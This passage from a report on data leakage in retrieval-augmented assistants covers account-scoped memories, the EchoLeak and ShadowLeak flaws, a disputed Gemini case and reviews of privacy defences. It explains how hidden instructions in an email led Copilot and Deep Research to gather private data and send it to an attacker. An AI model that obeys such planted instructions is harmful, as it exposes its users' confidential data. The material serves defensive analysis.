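El Yadini recommends filtering the output and calls this the only fix that holds. It should work well for tool calls and classifier results, because they have a recognisable structure and no customer needs to see them. It is less convincing for the procedures, because a support assistant has to use them in its answers and a filter that looks for copied text would miss a paraphrase. If customers should learn nothing from a procedure, it is safer to keep it out of the prompt with an authorisation filter.

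A long series of refusals proves little when the attempts are alike, as with the clean runs of isolated stores. The first 129 attempts were refused, but they all sought the same kind of information, and a tester who had stopped after 100 might have declared the assistant safe. El Yadini gives no success rate for the requests that worked, and warns that one can't be measured on the mock-up because it is simpler than the real system.

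### Memories tied to an account

The GPTs and the support assistant let all their users search the same files. The long-term memories of ChatGPT, Claude and agents built with Mem0 instead use an identifier to limit each search to the user's own records.

Gao and colleagues note that in ChatGPT's memory and in Mem0, the conversation itself triggers a search, so users don't have to ask for one. This is convenient, but a user may not notice when the assistant brings an old medical detail into a conversation about something else.

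The design works only if the identifier is correct. OpenAI and Anthropic run both the assistant and the login, so they can link the two directly. Mem0 runs inside other companies' agents, so it relies on each developer's software to supply the correct identifier.

A correct identifier controls who can search a memory but not where the assistant sends the results. The malicious tool in Gao and colleagues' experiment obtained its records because the assistant sent them to it. The best-documented case of this weakness in a widely used product involves office documents rather than memories.

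### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers office workers' questions from their emails, chats and documents. Microsoft states that Copilot can access only data that the signed-in user has permission to see. This is essentially the authorisation rule in the formal analysis.

In January 2025, the security company Aim Security found a way for an outsider with no account to get data out of Copilot without an employee clicking on anything. As Goldman (2025) describes in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, the attacker sends an employee an innocent-looking email with hidden instructions. When Copilot reads the email, it follows the instructions and gathers sensitive information from the employee's other files. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Copilot then encodes the data in an outgoing request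 that the attacker can observe.

Aim named the flaw EchoLeak. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* attributes it to design flaws typical of retrieval-augmented assistants. The retriever treats an email from a stranger like any other document the employee is allowed to read.

This is the same problem as in Bhatt and colleagues' example, where Bob's email causes Alice's assistant to reveal a revenue figure. The employee was entitled to read both the email and the internal files, so a filter that checks only the employee's permissions would have let Copilot retrieve them all. The system lacked an effective check on where the data went next.

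Narrower permissions would still have limited the damage, because an attacker who works through an employee's account can read at most what that employee can. Microsoft recommends giving users "just enough access" to do their jobs. In the clinic, a malicious email to the auditor could expose every patient's notes, while one to Brandt could expose only Brandt's.

Microsoft's record of the flaw, CVE-2025-32711, describes it as a way for an unauthorised attacker to disclose information over a network. The copy in GCVE (2025), a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, includes two severity scores on a scale of 0 to 10. Microsoft gave the flaw 9.3 (critical), and the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5 (high). In both assessments, the attacker needed no privileges and no help from the user. Microsoft's score is higher because Microsoft assumed that the damage could spread beyond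 the vulnerable component and that an attacker could also alter some data.

Microsoft took five months to fix the flaw. Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss told Goldman that was very long for a flaw like this. Microsoft tried a first fix in April, found related problems in May, and finished before Aim published its findings on June 11, 2025. Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so customers did not have to install anything.

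Microsoft also describes classifiers that detect and block injected instructions in Copilot. These may stop many attacks, but Gruss said that Microsoft had already tried to block EchoLeak at several points. He thinks the basic fault is that agents process trusted instructions and untrusted data together, and that a lasting solution must separate them more clearly or add mandatory controls around the agent. Aim sells protection for AI agents, so it benefits if customers think the problem is widespread, but the malicious-tool experiment does suggest that the problem extends beyond Copilot.

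ShadowLeak was a flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research, a feature that can search a user's Gmail account and the web. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes how an email with hidden instructions could make Deep Research find sensitive messages in the inbox and send their contents to an attacker's website. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August.

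### How often such leaks happen

EchoLeak and ShadowLeak show that products used by large organisations could leak private data in this way, but not how often this happened. Microsoft told Goldman that EchoLeak had not affected its customers. According to GCVE, the US cybersecurity agency CISA also listed no exploitation of EchoLeak three days after publication. There is also no public evidence that ShadowLeak was used in a campaign against real users.

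The lack of known victims is somewhat reassuring, but a theft of this kind can be hard to notice. In ShadowLeak, OpenAI's servers sent out the stolen data, so the user's browser and the employer's security software might have no trace of it, and the employer might not know there was a theft to report. The company that runs the service can search its own logs, but outsiders can't verify the result.

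Published accounts of these incidents can't be used to estimate how often leaks occur, because they include no count of either the leaks or the opportunities for them, such as conversations in which an assistant read a stranger's email. The accounts are also a selective sample, since security researchers look where they expect to find flaws and many companies never publish the results of tests they commission. An increase in published incidents could therefore mean that there were more leaks or that more people were looking for them.

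The severity scores don't measure how often attackers have exploited these flaws. A score of 9.3 reflects how easy an attack would be and how much harm it could do, so a flaw that nobody ever exploited can receive it. The test of custom GPTs is the only case here with a known total from which to calculate a rate, but it measured how many GPTs an attacker could exploit, not how many attackers had exploited.

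### The disputed Gemini case

In August 2026, Klub Kofta Studio, the solo developer of the tower defence game *Operation Octo*, claimed that Google's AI had revealed the contents of a private document. Some news reports call the product Gemini, and others Google's AI-powered Search. Android Authority's *Google's AI Search seemingly leaked unreleased game content* (2026) reports that a player had been asking the AI silly questions about the game and got some surprisingly obscure details. The developer suggested asking about future content, and the AI named an unreleased character, "Vantage Tripod".

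The developer says he had never mentioned the name to anyone and that, as far as he knows, it existed in digital form only in one of his Google Docs. He also told the news site Polygon that the name was not in the game's code or files, according to TechSpot's *Google's AI somehow knew a game secret*.

Google replied that it does not scan private Workspace content, including Docs, to train its foundational AI models. It added that its search engine may index a publicly shared document if someone posts the link where crawlers can find it. The denial does not fully answer the accusation, because a system can retrieve a document without being trained on it.

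Retrieval from the developer's account would be hard to explain too. eWeek's *Did Google AI Leak Unreleased Game Content From a Private Doc?* (2026) notes that Google offers an optional feature that personalises answers with a user's own connected content. But the person asking was a player, reportedly in a private browsing session, so this feature should not have given access to the developer's files.

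The AI may have guessed the name by luck. TechRadar's *Is Google Gemini trained on Google docs?* reports that fans already knew of a planned character called "Tripod Fish", so half of the name was public. The AI later told the player that it had made the name up, but this is weak evidence because a language model can't reliably identify where its answers came from. The name may also have appeared somewhere public that the developer had forgotten.

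Nobody has been able to repeat the result, though the same player and TechRadar both tried. A clean test is no longer possible because the developer's Reddit post about the incident made the name public, and the AI began to cite that post as its source.

A second developer, known as kallico, made a similar claim. According to InternetUA's *Gemini міг злити приватні дані з Google Docs* (2026), she asked Gemini for ideas for her game, and the ideas almost completely matched her private design document. Anthropic's Claude, which had no access to her Google files, gave her only generic ideas. The comparison suggests that Gemini used her document, but two models can give different answers for many reasons. If she was signed in and had let Gemini use her files, it may have shown her own document to her, which would not be a leak to anyone else.

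In the laboratory, researchers know what is in the datastore and can disconnect it to see whether the text still appears, as He and colleagues did. In the Gemini case, no log or citation connects the answer to the private file, so the incident can't count as an extraction from a datastore. eWeek advises organisations that see something similar to save the full question and answer, any citations and the access logs. The logs might at least show whether anything had opened the document.

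## What literature reviews and official guidance say about the defences

Known incidents in commercial products are too few to show which defences work, so a clinic has to rely mainly on published experiments. These are hard to compare because studies that report better "protection" may have measured different things. *Protection Is Not One Event*, the October 2026 review cited earlier, sorts studies by what they measured instead of by how the defence works.

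### What 118 studies measured

The reviewers searched research databases up to July 17, 2026, and found 8,978 unique records. They kept 925 after screening titles and abstracts, and obtained the full text of 824. Two of 32 trained annotators read each paper, and another reviewer settled disagreements. To qualify, a study had to change some part of a RAG system, such as its documents, index or answers, and measure the effect on protection. This left 118 studies. The reviewers excluded attack papers, benchmarks, surveys and untested proposals, so the 118 do not include papers that only describe an isolated architecture.

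Each study went into one class, according to its main measure:

| What the study mainly measured | Studies |
|---|---|
| Whether answers reproduce protected text | 8 |
| Whether answers contain personal identifiers, such as names or phone numbers | 6 |
| Whether an attacker can reconstruct documents by another route, such as from embeddings | 7 |
| A mathematical privacy limit or a statistical substitute for leakage | 6 |
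| Whether the system blocks access to restricted documents | 26 |
| Whether someone can detect that a system used certain documents | 18 |
| Whether the system resists planted content and credits its sources correctly | 47 |

Only the first three classes measure leakage directly. They contain 21 studies, or 17.8%.

That share depends on some debatable classifications. The reviewers put CanaryRAG in the detection class, although the measure they list for it is the share of chunks an attacker recovered. They put RAGFort, which has almost the same measure, in the first class. They put the encrypted store of Zhou, Feng and Yang in the access class, although its listed measures include the share of private text that leaked into answers. SEAL-Tag, which defends against the extraction of personal data, is also in the access class. Moving CanaryRAG, the encrypted store and SEAL-Tag to the first class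 would raise the share to about 20%, so direct measurement would still be rare.

The type of defence does not reliably predict what the study measured. Forty of the studies rerank the retrieved chunks or apply a similarity threshold, and their main measures fall into five of the seven classes.

### Why two zeros may not match

Two entries in the review both report that leakage fell to zero. For Arceo and Narsing, this is the cross-tenant leakage rate, which counts what the search returned. For a study of multilingual systems by Li, Fan and Zhuang, it is the share of documents from which any personal data reached an answer, with questions in English, Chinese and German. (Some leakage remained in other languages, at 7.5% for Arabic and 17.5% for Swahili.)

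If Adler's question fetches Brandt's note and a filter removes Brandt's name and phone number from the answer, Arceo and Narsing's measure counts a leak and the other measure does not. The results are reversed if Brandt's doctor asks about Brandt and the answer includes the phone number, because the doctor is allowed to read the note but the number still appears in an answer.

Exposure of unauthorised context and leakage in answers can differ within one system. In an experiment by Nutakki, exposure fell from 3.84% to zero, while leakage of sensitive answers fell from 2.91% to 0.04%. Before Namboothiri added a defence, 86.1% of queries retrieved unauthorised chunks, but a keyword check found leaks in at most 41.3% of answers.

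A near-zero result is also weak evidence for a defence if the attack would have failed without it. Chakraborttii and colleagues tried to reconstruct text from embeddings that a database had marked as deleted but kept in its index until the next rebuild. On clinical notes, the reconstructions scored only 0.009 for similarity to the original even without protection, because the attack handled medical language badly. The study still matters to a clinic, because deleting Brandt's note may not remove its embedding.

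### An output filter that stops copying but not questions

The reviewers also ran their own experiment with 192 Wikipedia articles and scientific papers. For each document, people wrote questions about three facts, which the attacker did not see. The attacker had three queries and could adapt each to the previous reply. The main defence was an output guard, which removed any run of eight words that matched a protected document.

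These are the results with the model Qwen3-8B, for 40 documents that the retriever had found. Copying means that the attacker obtained at least 20 consecutive tokens:

| Defences | Documents copied from | Hidden facts recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Output guard | 0% | 48.3% |
| Summary and output guard | 0% | 39.2% |
| Access filter and output guard | 0% | 22.5% |
| All three | 0% | 27.5% |

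The guard stopped long copies, but an attacker could still extract most of the facts. A test with one query would not have shown this, because the attacker recovered only 3.3% of the facts after one query and 5.0% after two.

Some of the recovered facts were probably not leaks. With the guard on, the attacker recovered 63% of the facts in Wikipedia articles but 24% of those in scientific papers, perhaps because the model already knew some of the Wikipedia facts. The access filter also kept documents that the user could ask about but not quote, so a fact recovered from one of these may be a permitted answer. The sample is too small to show whether adding a summary to the access filter and guard made any difference.

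Human raters judged a separate sample of 18 answers for each combination of model and defence. They found that 39% of Phi-4's answers with the guard on revealed a substantial part of the source, compared with none of Qwen3-8B's. A clinic would therefore have to test such a guard with its own model.

The experiment also tested what happens when ownership or permission labels are missing. If the filter let unlabelled documents through, 12.5% of the forbidden documents reached the model, and the attacker obtained long copied passages from 9.4% to 12.5% of them. If the filter treated unlabelled documents as forbidden, none got through, and ordinary answers became slightly less accurate. This precaution doesn't help with wrong labels, which also let through 12.5% of the forbidden documents.

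### How hard the attackers tried

Of the 118 studies, 108 report that their defence improved protection. *Protection Is Not One Event* warns against reading this as success, because researchers mostly tested their own defences and seldom used persistent attackers. In 51 studies the attacker had a single query, and in only 11 could the attacker make several queries and learn from the replies. Only 16 considered an authorised user who misuses permitted access, which isolation does least to prevent.

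The test data were often harmless as well. The most common dataset, which 35 studies used, consists of general-knowledge questions, and a low leakage rate on encyclopedia passages is weak evidence that a clinic's records would be safe. Twelve studies used the Enron emails and six used HealthCareMagic.

Access controls are among the more successful defences. An adaptive attacker recovered protected information in about one of the 26 access studies, compared with about three of the eight that measured copied text and two of the six that measured personal identifiers. This fits the formal argument that repeated questions cannot get around a fixed permission rule. But the numbers are small, and studies that never tried an adaptive attack count as having no recovery.

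### Access control is much discussed but little tested

In a systematic review from January 2026, Bodea and colleagues rated how thoroughly researchers had examined each privacy defence. They searched academic databases, as well as Google and YouTube for practitioners' material, and narrowed 388 academic results to 72 papers. They ended the search in July 2025 and excluded preprints less than a year old, so nearly all the isolation experiments described earlier were too recent to be included.

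They gave each defence a relevance score, for how many papers discussed it and in how much depth, and a maturity score:

maturity = (R + G + D) / 3

R is the share of those papers that published code, G the share that tested on more than one dataset, and D the share that discussed the cost of deployment. These are some of the scores for protecting stored data:

| Defence | Papers | Relevance | Maturity |
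|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymisation | 10 | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| Access control | 8 | 0.65 | 0.17 |
| Differential privacy | 5 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Synthetic data | 1 | 0.12 | 0.67 |

The maturity score gives a paper one point each for publishing its code, using several datasets and calculating the costs. The eight papers on access control earned four of a possible 24 points. Synthetic data scores much higher because its only paper met two of the three criteria. The score is a better guide to how researchers work than to which defence a clinic should choose, because a paper can meet all three criteria and still find that the defence fails.

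Bodea and colleagues judge defences against leaks from stored documents and against planted content to be more mature than those against backdoors, prompt injection and extraction from the model itself. Only 24% of the papers discuss practical matters such as speed or computing needs, and very few tested live systems.

Bodea and colleagues also found no study of how anonymisation and access control work together. Nobody had measured how much anonymising a clinic's notes would limit the damage when a filter fails. The two defences could also interfere with each other if the software that removes Brandt's name from a note also removes the information the system needs to put the note in Brandt's compartment.

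More generally, they found no experiments that applied several defences in sequence. The later test with an access filter, a summary and an output guard partly fills that gap, but it did not include anonymisation.

### Where isolation fits among other defences

*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* covers 135 works published up to April 2026 and sorts defences by where they act. It places isolation in a layer for access control and confidentiality, together with differential privacy, encryption and defences against membership inference. Of the 56 papers that mainly propose defences, 19 belong to this layer. Four cover ways to protect documents before they enter the datastore or to trace bad answers back to stored passages, 12 cover defences that work during retrieval, and 21 cover defences that act on what the system has retrieved.

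Of the 64 attack papers, 42 begin by planting content in the datastore, and 16 try to extract or infer private data. Isolation can keep one tenant's planted document away from another tenant, but not from users who are allowed to read it. The attack on EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot, used an email that the victim was allowed to read. The survey therefore recommends a control at every stage, each tested against an attacker who knows how the defence works.

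The survey also separates attacks on a target chosen in advance from broader ones, such as copying as much of an unknown datastore as possible. Of the 64 attack papers, 31 study broad attacks, but only two of the 56 defence papers address them. This gap matters less for a fixed permission rule than for differential privacy, where privacy losses can add up over many answers.

These counts cover only a selection of papers, which experts made after a language model had screened the literature. They chose 132 of the 552 papers that qualified and added three more. The classes also depend partly on judgement. For example, the survey places SEAL-Tag among defences that act after retrieval, while *Protection Is Not One Event* counts it as access control.

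According to the survey, access and privacy controls commonly reduce answer quality, speed or retrieval quality, and many defences that act after retrieval need extra computation or access to the model's internals. The size of these drawbacks varies widely. In one entry in *Protection Is Not One Event*, a differentially private datastore cut the accuracy of membership inference from 70.2% to 53.6%, close to guessing, while task accuracy fell by 2.6%. In another, a similarity threshold reduced copying, but the overlap between the system's answers and the reference answers dropped from 0.39 to 0.13. The isolation tests showed that an access filter inside the database can have much smaller drawbacks, provided the labels are right.

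### Official guidance

*Securing RAG* (2025) pairs the risks at each stage with countermeasures and combines them with general security guidelines and industry standards. This combination suits isolation because several of the ways isolation fails, such as stolen passwords and shared logs, are ordinary security problems. However, a list of countermeasures doesn't show how much each one reduces leakage, which has to be measured.

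ANSSI, France's national cybersecurity agency, published a guide to RAG security, *Recommandations de sécurité pour un système d'IA générative à enrichissement contextuel (RAG)*, on November 17, 2026. It covers confidentiality, integrity and availability, and the risks in how a system accesses, selects and uses outside information. ANSSI warns that attackers already use some of the published attacks on the components of these systems. This goes further than the public record on EchoLeak and ShadowLeak, which includes no known victims. But the warning covers more than data theft, so it does not establish that anyone has used an extraction attack against a real datastore.

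ANSSI expressly left privacy and the protection of personal data out of its 2024 general guide to generative AI. The English version, *Security recommendations for a generative AI system*, bases its advice on threats known at the time and tells organisations to have their own IT administrators or security managers validate it before using it. A clinic could start by storing a test note with no owner label and checking that no patient's question retrieves it.
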